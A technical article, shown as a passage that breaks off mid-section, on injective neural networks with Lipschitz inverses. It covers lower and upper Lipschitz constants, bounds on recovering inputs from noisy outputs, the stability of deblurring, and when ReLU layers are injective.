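# Injective neural networks with Lipschitz inverses, and what they offer for understanding and controlling learned maps

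## Injectivity and Lipschitz constants

A neural network is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output, so one can in principle recover an input from its output. Outputs usually contain some error, though, from rounding or measurement, and injectivity alone doesn't limit how much a tiny output error can change the reconstructed input. If the network's inverse also has a finite Lipschitz constant, inversion magnifies errors by no more than that factor. These properties matter because many uses of a trained model involve inverting it, such as finding out what a hidden layer retains about the input or steering the model to a chosen output.

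### Networks as functions

Once training has finished, the weights stop changing and the network is a fixed function f from vectors of n numbers to vectors of m numbers. A network with two hidden layers, for example, computes

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂),

where the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are vectors of offsets, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors that the inner layers produce are the network's hidden states. Stopping the computation at a hidden state also gives a function of the input, so every definition below applies to part of a network as well as to the whole.

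A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output or the same hidden state. An injective map has no collisions. The range of a map is the set of outputs it can produce. If the range fills the whole output space, the map is surjective, and a map that is both injective and surjective is bijective. As a map from real numbers to real numbers, eˣ is injective but not surjective, since its range contains only the positive numbers. Its inverse, the logarithm, is defined only on that range. Injective networks are often not surjective either. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that turn a short vector into a longer one, as image generators do. Even when such a network is injective on all input vectors, its inverse exists only on its range, and most vectors of the output's length lie outside that range.

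### The constants μ and ν

Write ‖x − x'‖ for the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. The quantitative version of injectivity compares distances before and after the map:

μ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ ν‖x − x'‖.

The lower Lipschitz constant μ is the largest number for which the left inequality holds for every pair of inputs, and the upper Lipschitz constant ν is the smallest for which the right inequality holds for every pair. A map with a positive μ and a finite ν is bi-Lipschitz. The notation follows *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024).

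If μ is positive, f is injective and its inverse on the range is Lipschitz with constant 1/μ. Dividing the left inequality by μ gives ‖x − x'‖ ≤ (1/μ)‖f(x) − f(x')‖. If two outputs are equal, the right side is zero, so the inputs are equal too. Otherwise, the inputs are at most 1/μ times as far apart as the outputs, which gives the Lipschitz bound on the inverse. The textbook *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) gives the same argument and calls maps with a positive lower bound "stable".

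The ratio ν/μ is the distortion. It equals 1 for a map that rescales all distances by the same factor, and it is the same for f and its inverse. When two maps are composed, the combined μ is at least the product of their μ's, and the combined ν is at most the product of their ν's. These bounds can be very loose. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, give the example of two matrices, one that multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and divides the second by 100, and one that does the reverse. Applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constants are both 1, while the products are 1/10,000 and 10,000.

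Papers use the term "inverse Lipschitz" for different constants. Wang and colleagues call μ the "inverse Lipschitz" bound. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, use the same phrase for a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the inverse map, which is 1/μ. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi define the "inverse Lipschitz constant" as μ but elsewhere in the same paper describe it as the Lipschitz constant of the inverse function. If μ = 0.1, the two meanings give 0.1 and 10. From here on, μ is always the lower Lipschitz constant, and 1/μ is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse.

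### Two examples

The matrix diag(2, 0.1) doubles the first coordinate of a vector and divides the second by ten. It scales the length of every vector by a factor between 0.1 and 2, so μ = 0.1, ν = 2 and the distortion is 20. The inverse halves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by ten. An output error of 0.01 therefore becomes an input error of 0.1 in the second coordinate, but 0.005 in the first. The constant 1/μ = 10 is the most the inverse can amplify an error in any direction. The determinant can't replace this constant, because diag(1000, 0.001) has determinant 1, the same as the identity matrix, but a distortion of a million.

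The function f(x) = x³ is a bijection on the real numbers, yet its μ is 0. It maps the inputs 0 and 0.01 to 0 and 0.000001, shrinking the distance between them by a factor of 10,000, and this factor grows without limit for inputs closer to zero. The inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Near zero, an output error of one millionth can correspond to an input error of one hundredth. On the interval from 1 to 2, the same function has μ = 3 and ν = 12, while on the whole line ν is infinite because x³ gets ever steeper. Both constants depend on the set of inputs as well as the map, so they are meaningless unless the set is specified.

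### Jacobians, and why good ones are not enough

Near an input x, a differentiable network behaves almost like a matrix, its Jacobian J(x), whose entries are the rates at which each output changes with each input. The largest singular value of J(x) is the most it stretches any direction, and the smallest is the least, provided the output has at least as many dimensions as the input. These are local versions of ν and μ. They are 2 and 0.1 at every point for diag(2, 0.1), and for x³ the only singular value is 3x², which is zero at x = 0.

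For a differentiable map on the whole space, as Behrmann and colleagues note, ν is the supremum of the largest singular value over all points. But μ can be smaller than the infimum of the smallest singular value. Suppose a string about 6.27 long is bent into a circle of radius 1, with a gap of 0.01 between its ends. Bending doesn't stretch or squeeze the string along its length, so the Jacobian's one singular value is 1 everywhere, and no two points of the string coincide. But the ends were 6.27 apart and are now 0.01 apart, so μ is below 0.002. If the gap closes, the ends collide and the map is no longer injective, though the singular value is still 1 everywhere. This is why *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026), which reads the two constants off the singular values, requires the map to be onto the entire space as well as injective. The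 straight line between any two outputs then stays inside the range, so the inverse is defined all along it.

The string goes from one dimension into two, but equal dimensions do not cure the problem. Alexandrov (2020), in *Around Efimov's differential test for homeomorphism*, gives the map

f(x₁, x₂) = (e^(x₁) sin x₂, e^(x₁) cos x₂).

The map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (e^(x₁) cos x₂, e^(x₁) sin x₂) has a Jacobian determinant that is never zero, yet adding 2π to x₂ leaves the output unchanged, so every point of the range comes from infinitely many inputs. Both singular values of the Jacobian equal e^(x₁), so in the half-plane x₁ ≥ 0 the map does not shrink infinitesimal steps, but it still sends different inputs to the same output. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) states that a determinant that never vanishes guarantees global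 invertibility. That is true on a line, where a continuous derivative that is never zero keeps one sign, but false in the plane. The paper's certification method is unaffected by the error because it looks directly for distinct inputs with the same output. It computes the greatest distance between two such inputs in a region, and the map is injective on the region exactly when that distance is zero.

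By Hadamard's theorem, a continuously differentiable map from n-dimensional space to itself is bijective with a differentiable inverse exactly when its Jacobian determinant never vanishes and its outputs go to infinity whenever its inputs do. *On Hadamard's global inverse function theorem (On global inversion of homogeneous maps)* (2013) quotes Gordon's remark that most people do not believe this when they first see it. Alexandrov explains that the map is also a bijection if the norm of its inverse Jacobian stays below one fixed number at every point of the space. The half-plane example shows that a bound on only part of the space is not enough.

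A check at sampled points therefore proves very little. Some generative models use a training penalty that keeps the smallest singular value away from zero at the training examples. This is necessary for a positive μ, but Puthawala and colleagues point out that it is not sufficient. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether even a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP.

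### Too few dimensions

No continuous map from n-dimensional space into a space of fewer dimensions can be injective. This is easy to prove for a map from the plane to a single number. Any two points with different outputs can be joined by two paths that meet only at their ends. The output varies continuously along each path, so each path contains a point where the output is halfway between the values at the ends. These are two different points with the same output, so the map is not injective.

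The general case needs a theorem that Brouwer published in 1912: if a continuous map from n-dimensional space to itself is injective, then every output is the center of a small n-dimensional ball made up entirely of outputs. If a continuous map from n dimensions into m < n dimensions were injective, padding each of its outputs with n − m zeros would give a continuous injective map into n dimensions. But the padded outputs all lie on a flat m-dimensional slice, which contains no n-dimensional ball, so the original map cannot be injective.

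Consider an image classifier that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns 1,000 scores. Treated as a map on continuous pixel values, it must give some distinct images the same scores, however it is trained. Such pairs exist arbitrarily close to any given image, because Brouwer's theorem also holds on small open regions. The final scores therefore cannot determine the image, but the hidden state after an early layer might. A layer with 64 filters at half the resolution produces a hidden state of 802,816 numbers, which is large enough to allow injectivity but does not guarantee it. If an early layer maps two images to the same hidden state, every later layer also gives them the same output.

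A continuous map from n-dimensional space to itself with μ > 0 is surjective. Its range is open by Brouwer's theorem and closed because μ is positive, and the only nonempty set that is both open and closed is the whole space. Wang and colleagues can therefore define the inverse everywhere, not only on the range.

### Injective on which inputs?

Real inputs occupy a small part of the input space, so a network that has many pairs of inputs that share an output may still be injective on the real ones. For example, ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, yet it is injective on vectors whose coordinates are all positive. Cui and colleagues measured local injectivity for a small random network with one input and one output. The largest interval around the input −1 on which the network is injective has radius 0.322. No other input within 0.553 of −1 has the same output as −1, though some other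 pairs of inputs in that wider interval share an output.

Photographs are often idealised as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface of k dimensions inside the full pixel space, with k far below 150,528. The dimension argument then applies to k, so 1,000 scores could determine a photograph if k were small enough. How small k is remains an empirical question. Injectivity on the surface also guarantees nothing for inputs off it, and a deliberately altered image may well be off it.

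Text is different again because the prompts up to a given length form a finite set. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain parts that are not injective on continuous vectors. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under standard random initialisation and gradient training, different prompts get different hidden states at the last token with probability one.

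Even the dimension obstruction disappears on a finite set, but different inputs can have outputs that are very close together. The rule f(a, b) = a + √2·b turns two numbers into one, so it has collisions on the plane, but it has none on pairs of whole numbers because √2 is irrational. When a and b range from 0 to 9, the closest two outputs differ by about 0.07. When they range from 0 to 99, the outputs of (99, 0) and (0, 70) differ by only about 0.005. The separation margin of a set is the smallest distance between the outputs of two different inputs. Both this margin and μ are positive for every injective map on a finite set, so only their sizes are informative. A proof that prompts never collide doesn't rule out an arbitrarily small margin.

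### What people hope to gain

The most direct hope is to recover a network's inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct prompts from hidden states, and Puthawala and colleagues consider scientific problems that require inferring an object from indirect measurements.

Others want to prevent excessive invariance, where a network's output stays the same even though its input has changed in a way that matters, as when it assigns two images with different meanings to the same class. A large enough μ prevents this for the map it describes. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a training penalty on the singular values of each layer to keep distinct inputs distinguishable in the hidden state. The penalty encourages this property but does not guarantee it. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi say that using bi-Lipschitz maps to defend against adversarial inputs is underexplored.

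The remaining hope is control, which means choosing an input that produces a wanted output. For systems that change over time, *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) builds models whose inverses have Lipschitz constant 1/μ, and uses those inverses to compute control signals. *LOInK* (2026) applies bi-Lipschitz networks to inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand in the right place. Injectivity guarantees that at most one input produces each wanted output, but control also needs the wanted output to lie in the map's range, since otherwise no input produces it.

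## How accurately an input can be recovered from an output

Suppose someone knows a network f and wants to recover an input x* from the observation y = f(x*) + e, where the error e has length at most ε. The error might come from a sensor or from rounding. The constants μ and ν bound the best achievable worst-case recovery error from above and below.

### The recovery bound

The observer can't count on finding an input whose output is exactly y, because the error may have pushed y out of the range. But they can accept any input x that fits the observation within ε, meaning ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ ε. At least one such input exists, since x* itself qualifies. For every x that fits, the triangle inequality gives

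‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − y‖ + ‖y − f(x*)‖ ≤ 2ε.

Outputs are always at least μ times as far apart as their inputs, so

‖x − x*‖ ≤ 2ε/μ.

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, every input that fits the observation lies within 0.2 of the true one.

The bound includes a factor of 2 because y may lie outside the range. For this reason, *An introduction to finite element methods for inverse coefficient problems* (2021) warns that a Lipschitz estimate for the inverse doesn't immediately give an error estimate for noisy measurements. If y lies inside the range and the observer takes its exact preimage, the first term vanishes and the bound is ε/μ, or 0.1. The same derivation covers a search that stops early. If the best input found so far produces an output at distance r from y, the error in that input is at most (r + ε)/μ, and the observer can compute r. For example, if the search stops at r = 0.03, the error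 is at most 0.4.

The argument also limits how large a false detail in a reconstruction can be. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study reconstructed images that contain realistic but false details. They prove that if a reconstruction agrees with the measurements to within the noise level ε, any false detail in it changes the measurements by at most 2ε. Their theorem doesn't assume a positive μ, so a false detail that barely affects the measurements may still be large. If μ is positive, the detail can't be larger than 2ε/μ.

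### A floor under every method

Conversely, no method can guarantee an error below ε/ν, however much computing time it uses. If two possible inputs a and b are 2ε/ν apart, their outputs are at most 2ε apart, so the point halfway between the outputs is within ε of both. An observer who sees that point can't tell whether the input was a or b. For any guess z, the distances from z to a and to b add up to at least 2ε/ν, so one of them is at least ε/ν. For ν = 2 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.005.

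The bounds of 0.005 and 0.2 differ by a factor of 40, twice the distortion. For the matrix diag(2, 0.1), which has exactly these constants, the inputs that fit a given observation fill an ellipse that extends 0.005 from its centre in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The true input may be at one end and the observer's choice at the other, so the bound of 0.2 can't be improved if the observer may choose any point in the ellipse. An observer who picks the centre is never off by more than 0.1, and no method can guarantee less. The best possible guarantee for this matrix is therefore ε/μ, 20 times the lower bound from ν alone. For the map that doubles every vector, the best guarantee is exactly 0.005.

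*On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version that needs neither injectivity nor Lipschitz constants. Each observation has a set of inputs that could have produced it. The best achievable worst-case error is at least half the width of the widest such set and at most its full width. If μ is positive, this width is at most 2ε/μ. The paper calls worst-case bounds "very pessimistic" and proves a matching pair of inequalities for average error, which requires a probability distribution over inputs and errors.

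For a trained network μ is usually unknown, so it can make sense to estimate the width directly. Iagaru and colleagues select the inputs in a data set whose outputs fit a given measurement, and find the largest distance between any two of them. This estimate approaches the true width from below as the data set grows, so it can reveal an ambiguity but can't rule one out. For a small ReLU network, the optimisation that Cui and colleagues use to find collisions could in principle give an upper limit on the width. It currently requires the two outputs to be equal, and one would relax this to allow outputs up to 2ε apart, because two inputs can produce the same observation exactly when their outputs are that close. Their program needs two binary variables for every input coordinate and every neuron, so it takes a lot of computation for large networks.

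### Twenty layers

Each layer keeps any two inputs at least μ times as far apart as they were, so the lower bounds for successive layers multiply. For twenty layers with μ = 0.9, the combined bound is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so inverting all of them magnifies an error by a factor of at most about 8. With μ = 0.5, the bound is only about one millionth, so an error could grow about a million times. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding alone could then ruin the reconstruction, even if the network has an exact mathematical inverse.

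The layers' upper constants ν multiply in the same way, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a two-line proof. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already used their product as a conservative measure of how unstable an image classifier could be.

The product of the layers' μ values is often a far too pessimistic estimate of the network's true μ. The two are equal only if the direction that the first layer shrinks most comes out aligned with the direction that the second layer shrinks most, and so on through all twenty layers. Twenty copies of diag(1, 0.5) meet this condition and shrink the second coordinate by a factor of about a million. Replacing ten of them with diag(0.5, 1) leaves every layer's μ at 0.5 and the product unchanged, but each coordinate is now halved only ten times, so the true μ is about 0.001, a thousand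 times the product. In a nonlinear network, a layer's μ may also be small only because of inputs that the earlier layers never produce, which can make the product even more pessimistic.

Treating several layers at once gives tighter bounds. In a purely linear network, one can multiply the weight matrices before taking the norm, which accounts for cancellations between layers. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) shows that this case gives the tightest of its bounds on ν. Its loosest bound applies when the nonlinear functions are only known not to increase distances. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) separates a linear part from each nonlinear function and multiplies the linear parts before taking norms, which gives a bound on ν that is never worse than the product over layers. A smaller ν raises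 the floor ε/ν but doesn't change the guarantee 2ε/μ. Improving that guarantee requires a larger lower bound on μ. If the network is bijective and its inverse also consists of layers, the same techniques can bound the inverse's Lipschitz constant, 1/μ.

### Finite sets of inputs

On a finite set of inputs, recovery can be exact despite the error. Let m be the separation margin of the set. If the observation is less than m/2 from the true output, it is more than m/2 from every other output, so the observer can recover the input exactly by picking the nearest output.

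von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves a related theorem about errors in the map itself. Suppose that someone replaces f by another map g on the same finite set, and that no output moves by more than r. If r < m/2, then g is still injective. For any two different inputs s and t,

‖g(s) − g(t)‖ ≥ ‖f(s) − f(t)‖ − ‖g(s) − f(s)‖ − ‖g(t) − f(t)‖ ≥ m − 2r > 0.

The limit m/2 can't be raised, because g can have a collision even if no output moves by more than m/2. For example, g can send the two inputs whose outputs are closest together to the point halfway between those outputs, and leave every other output unchanged.

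Rounding is a change of this kind. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves it by at most δ/2, so a vector of d coordinates moves by at most √d·δ/2. This is less than m/2 whenever δ < m/√d, so von Strauss concludes that rounding with such a step can't create collisions. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the step has to be below 1/64 of the margin m.

Rounding with a step larger than the margin may or may not merge different outputs. The map f(a, b) = a + √2·b on whole numbers from 0 to 99 has a margin of about 0.005. The outputs of (99, 0) and (0, 70) are this close, but rounding to two decimals, a step of 0.01, keeps them distinct as 99.00 and 98.99. The same rounding turns the outputs of (99, 1) and (0, 71) both into 100.41. Coarse rounding also causes collisions in language models, where von Strauss saw some after rounding hidden states to 4 bits.

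### Determined, stable, computable

"The input can be recovered" may mean that the output determines the input, that it does so stably, or that someone can compute the input in a reasonable time. Injectivity guarantees only the first. A positive μ also guarantees stability, though the error factor may be too large to be useful, and neither property provides an algorithm for computing the input.

Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. The continuity condition is weak. Every continuous injective map on a closed and bounded set of inputs has a continuous inverse, but the reconstruction error may go to zero much more slowly than the measurement error ε, as when inverting x³ near zero. Logarithmic stability is much worse. In its simplest form, the reconstruction error shrinks like 1/log(1/ε), so halving it requires squaring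 ε, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Poor stability can also mean that a larger network is needed to represent the inverse. *A Unified DeepONet Framework for Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) derives ReLU network sizes that are sufficient to approximate an inverse to a given accuracy. The size grows as a power of the required precision under Lipschitz stability, but exponentially under logarithmic stability. These are upper bounds, so smaller networks might be enough.

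Having more measurements than unknowns does not guarantee stability. *An introduction to finite element methods for inverse coefficient problems* considers how to find a material property inside an object from measurements of how the object responds. Its small example has 9 unknown pixel values and 64 measurements. In its numerical tests, the instability grew roughly exponentially with the number of pixels.

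An output can stably determine its input even when computing that input is infeasible. RSA encryption with a public key N permutes the numbers from 0 to N − 1, and its security depends on nobody being able to undo the permutation in reasonable time without the private key. Write the numbers as vectors of n binary digits. Different outputs are at least 1 apart and inputs are at most √n apart, so μ is at least 1/√n, or about 0.02 for 2,048 digits. An output with an error shorter than 1/2 still determines the input exactly. A ReLU network can carry out the same encryption on binary inputs, so a network can have a μ of this size on those inputs and still be hard to invert.

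The best possible reconstruction method may be uncomputable. Gottschling and colleagues give a formula for it, which returns, for each observation, the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any input compatible with that observation. But they note that for many problems an algorithm can compute such methods only up to some fixed accuracy, and whether the method is useful depends on that limit.

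### Why deblurring needs assumptions

A blurred photograph may determine the sharp one completely and still be almost useless for reconstructing it. Two pixels are enough to see why. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, use a matrix that turns the values (p, q) into

((1 + t)p + q, p + (1 + t)q).

The map can be seen as a blur of a two-pixel image. It multiplies the sum of the two pixels by 2 + t and their difference by t, so it is injective for every t > 0, with μ = t and ν = 2 + t.

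Let t = 0.01. The sharp pair (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1.006, 1.004). If noise lowers the first number by 0.001 and raises the second by 0.001, the camera records (1.005, 1.005), and exact inversion returns (0.5, 0.5), with no edge between the pixels. The opposite noise gives (0.7, 0.3), with an edge twice as strong as the real one. In full-size images too, each pattern that the blur can weaken has its own singular value. Inverting the blur divides the noise in each pattern by that value, which tends to be smallest for fine detail.

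Replacing the exact inverse with a neural network doesn't avoid this problem. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To be or not to be stable, that is the question*, prove a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Suppose a method deblurs every noiseless image with an error of at most η. Take a sharp image x and form x' by adding the pattern that the blur weakens most, at a strength that changes the blurred image by a vector e of length ε. The blur scales this pattern by μ, so x' is ε/μ away from x. Given the blurred version of x', the method must produce an image within η of x', because the data may be noiseless. But the same data could also come from x with noise e, in which case the error is at least ε/μ − η. If μ is tiny, the method must either have a large η or amplify some noise enormously.

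The solution is to assume something about the image in advance. If x and x' can't both be real photographs, the method no longer has to recover both. This assumption restricts the input set, and the constant μ may be much larger on the smaller set. Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method, prefers solutions of small norm. In its basic form it multiplies the noise in a pattern with singular value σ by σ/(σ² + λ) instead of 1/σ, where λ is a chosen positive number. This factor never exceeds 1/(2√λ), which is about 0.9 for λ = 0.31, the value Evangelista and colleagues chose. In the two-pixel example it would also remove nearly all of the difference between the pixels, whether the edge was real or not. At the extreme, a method that returns the same average image every time is perfectly stable but provides no information about the input.

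Evangelista and colleagues tested the trade-off on blurred 256-by-256-pixel greyscale crops of street photographs. They trained one network on noiseless blurred images. In a second, stabilised version, the image first went through three steps of a regularised solver. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their stability constant, which measures the extra error per unit of noise beyond the worst error on noiseless images, was 36.7 for the plain network and 0.158 for the stabilised one. Converted to root-mean-square error per pixel, the plain network's worst error rose from about 0.03 without noise to about 0.4 with it. The stabilised network's stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, which is about twice the plain network's error without noise and about a sixth of it with noise.

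The noise in this experiment was random, not designed to fool the network. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove in *The troublesome kernel* that instabilities in learned reconstruction are typically not rare and can occur under completely random noise. Training on noisy images helps, but it builds in an assumption about the noise. When Evangelista and colleagues trained a network with noise of 0.025, its stability constant was 0.09 at that noise level and 0.84 at five times that level.

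Assumptions about the input can make a very unstable problem Lipschitz stable. *Global uniqueness and Lipschitz-stability for the inverse Robin transmission problem* (2018) gives the example of an unknown that is constant on each cell of a fixed grid and lies between known limits. A finer grid makes the reconstruction more sensitive to noise, so the stability constant helps in deciding how fine a grid to use.

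A wrong assumption loosens the error bound, however. Suppose the true input lies a distance d outside the assumed set. Replacing it by the nearest point of the set changes the output by up to νd, which acts as additional measurement error. The recovery bound becomes d + 2(ε + νd)/μ, with μ now measured on the assumed set. For ν = 2, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of d = 0.01 raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.61. *Infinite-dimensional inverse problems with finite measurements* (2019) finds the same amplification of modelling errors in its setting, where the factor can be very large for severely ill-posed problems.

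### Distance is not meaning

All these bounds measure error as a distance between vectors. In an image of 65,536 pixels, an error of length 0.2 could be an invisible change of less than 0.001 in every pixel, or a change of 0.2 in a single pixel. Moving a finely striped pattern sideways by one pixel changes almost every value, though a person would call it the same picture.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of a learned method for speeding up MRI scans, in which 94.5% of the accelerated scans had good or fair image quality. Yet 84.8% of them contained new artifacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease. Because standard measures of image error often miss such details, they measure distance only within small regions of interest. They also say that no single threshold can perfectly separate false details from harmless differences.

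For text, von Strauss measures the distance between two prompts by counting the positions where their tokens differ. By this measure, "do not open the valve" and "do now open the valve" are as close as two different prompts of that length can be. The theorem of Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues holds for almost any distance, including one based on meaning. But someone would first have to define that distance, and a μ measured in pixels or tokens would not apply to it.

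## When ReLU layers are injective, and how stably

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. An output of zero therefore shows only that the result was not positive. A ReLU layer is injective if, for every input, the positive results are enough to determine that input.

### The spanning condition

A ReLU layer with two inputs, three neurons and no offsets is not injective if its weight vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in evenly spaced directions. The input (1, 0) gives the sums 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the input (1, 0.1) gives 1, −0.41 and −0.59, so both produce the output (1, 0, 0). Only the first neuron has a positive sum for these inputs, and that sum doesn't depend on the second coordinate. At the input (−1, 0), the other two neurons have positive sums, which together determine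 both coordinates.

A neuron is active at an input if its sum for that input is zero or more. Puthawala and colleagues proved that a layer without offsets is injective exactly when, for every input, the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space, meaning that no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

Suppose the active weight vectors at x don't span the input space. Then some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and a step in that direction leaves every active sum unchanged. The inactive sums are strictly negative, so they stay negative if the step is small enough. The output is then unchanged, so the layer is not injective.

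Conversely, suppose the condition holds and two inputs x and y have the same output. Any neuron that is active at their midpoint has equal sums at x and y. If its output at x and y is positive, both sums equal that output. If its output is zero, neither sum is positive, but their average is at least zero, so both are zero. The neuron's weight vector is therefore perpendicular to x − y. The weight vectors of these neurons span the space, so x = y.

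*Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) states that the same condition works for layers with offsets if the sums include them. A simpler test from Puthawala and colleagues discards every neuron with a negative offset and checks the rest without offsets. A layer that passes is injective, but a layer that fails can also be injective, contrary to what they state. For example, the layer (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(−x − 0.5)) is injective because the first neuron is active for x ≥ −1 and the second for x ≤ −0.5. It fails the test because discarding the second neuron leaves ReLU(x), which is not injective.

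But adding offsets can't make a layer injective if its weights fail the condition without them. For large enough inputs, the offsets are negligible, so the active neurons are nearly always the same as they would be without offsets. Any minimum width for layers without offsets therefore also applies to layers with them.

### Twice as many neurons as inputs

An injective ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n neurons, so its expansivity, the ratio of output dimension to input dimension, is at least 2. If an input x is not perpendicular to any weight vector, the neurons active at x are inactive at −x, and vice versa. The weight vectors in each group must span the input space, so each group has at least n neurons. An early layer of an image classifier, with 150,528 inputs and 802,816 outputs, has an expansivity of 5.3, so it meets this minimum.

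Exactly 2n neurons are enough if they come in opposite pairs. Puthawala and colleagues take an invertible n-by-n matrix B and a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, and stack B on top of −DB. If b is a row of B and d the matching entry of D, then either b or −db is active at any given input, so the active weight vectors always include every row of B up to a nonzero factor. Inverting the layer is easy, because

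b·x = ReLU(b·x) − ReLU(−d b·x)/d.

This gives every entry of Bx, and multiplying by the inverse of B gives x. The layer can also have any number of additional neurons with arbitrary weights.

Every injective layer with exactly 2n neurons has this form, apart from the order of the rows. If some weight vector had no partner pointing the opposite way, some hyperplane through the origin would contain it and no other weight vector. The other 2n − 1 vectors would lie on the two sides, so one side would have at most n − 1 of them. Tilting the hyperplane slightly would move the unpaired vector to the other side. An input perpendicular to the tilted hyperplane and pointing towards the smaller side would then activate at most n − 1 neurons, which is too few for injectivity.

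A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and its full weight matrix can be enormous. Puthawala and colleagues prove that checking one small patch can be enough. If the filters, placed at every position where they fit inside the patch, satisfy the spanning condition there, the layer is injective on the whole image.

They also tested whether injectivity helps in practice. DCGAN, a standard image generator, has several ReLU layers with an expansivity of 2, but its filters don't come in opposite pairs, so those layers aren't injective. They built a version with paired filters and trained both versions on two collections of face photographs, CelebA and FFHQ. They then trained a second network to recover the 256 random numbers that had produced each generated image, and compared the distribution of the recovered numbers with the true one. With the injective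 generator, the squared distance between the distributions fell from 33.9 to 18.6 on CelebA and from 19.6 to 9.9 on FFHQ. Image quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (lower is better), improved from 50.6 to 39.3 on CelebA but worsened from 47.2 to 61.2 on FFHQ.

### Random weights need more neurons

Networks usually start training with random weights, which raises the question of how wide a random layer must be to be injective. Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and there are no offsets. At any fixed input, each neuron is active with probability one half, so slightly more than 2n neurons are typically enough to determine that input. An earlier paper had suggested a width of 2.1n for this reason.

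But injectivity depends on the worst input, which depends on the weights. An input that points away from the average of the weight vectors makes unusually many neurons inactive. Puthawala and colleagues found that, at an expansivity of 2.1, such an input leaves fewer than n neurons active with high probability. When they moved gradually from this input towards images of handwritten digits, many of the images along the way shared their output with infinitely many others.

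With normally distributed weights, any n weight vectors span the space with probability one, so the layer is injective exactly when every nonzero input activates at least n neurons. Puthawala and colleagues proved that as n grows at a fixed expansivity, the probability of injectivity goes to zero if the expansivity is 3.3 or less, and to one if it is 10.5 or more.

*The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, 2026) raises the lower limit to 4 with a short argument. The argument starts with slightly fewer than 2n of the neurons. By a classical theorem, with probability approaching one there is an input at which all of them are inactive. The choice of this input doesn't depend on the remaining neurons, so about half of those are active there. If the total number of neurons is below 4n by a fixed proportion, fewer than n neurons are active at this input, so the layer isn't injective.

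Lowering the upper limit was harder. Other researchers reduced it to 9.091, and a non-rigorous geometric calculation suggested that the true threshold was about 8.34. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, treated the number of active neurons as the energy of the spherical perceptron, a known model in statistical physics, so that the worst input is the state of lowest energy. They proved that layers with an expansivity above about 7.65 are injective with probability approaching one, which refuted the figure of 8.34. Using non-rigorous methods from physics, they predicted a threshold of about 6.698. *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates* (2024) took a different approach, and its successive approximations include 6.7157 and 6.7004.

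Xie then proved that there is a single sharp threshold between 4 and 7, and that the formula from physics gives its exact value. Evaluating the formula numerically again gives about 6.698, but no proof confirms the decimals. A random layer therefore needs more than three times as many neurons as the paired construction. The threshold describes layers only at the start of training, because trained weights are no longer independent random draws.

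### From injectivity to a lower constant

The active sets that determine whether a ReLU layer is injective also determine its lower Lipschitz constant μ up to a factor of two.

For a given input x, let A(x) be the largest number such that

Σ ⟨wᵢ, v⟩² ≥ A(x)‖v‖² for every vector v,

where the sum runs over the neurons active at x. Mathematicians call A(x) the lower frame bound of those weight vectors. Its square root is the smallest singular value of the matrix that has them as rows, so A(x) is positive exactly when they span the space. Let A be the smallest value of A(x) over all inputs. A layer has only finitely many possible active sets, so some input attains this minimum.

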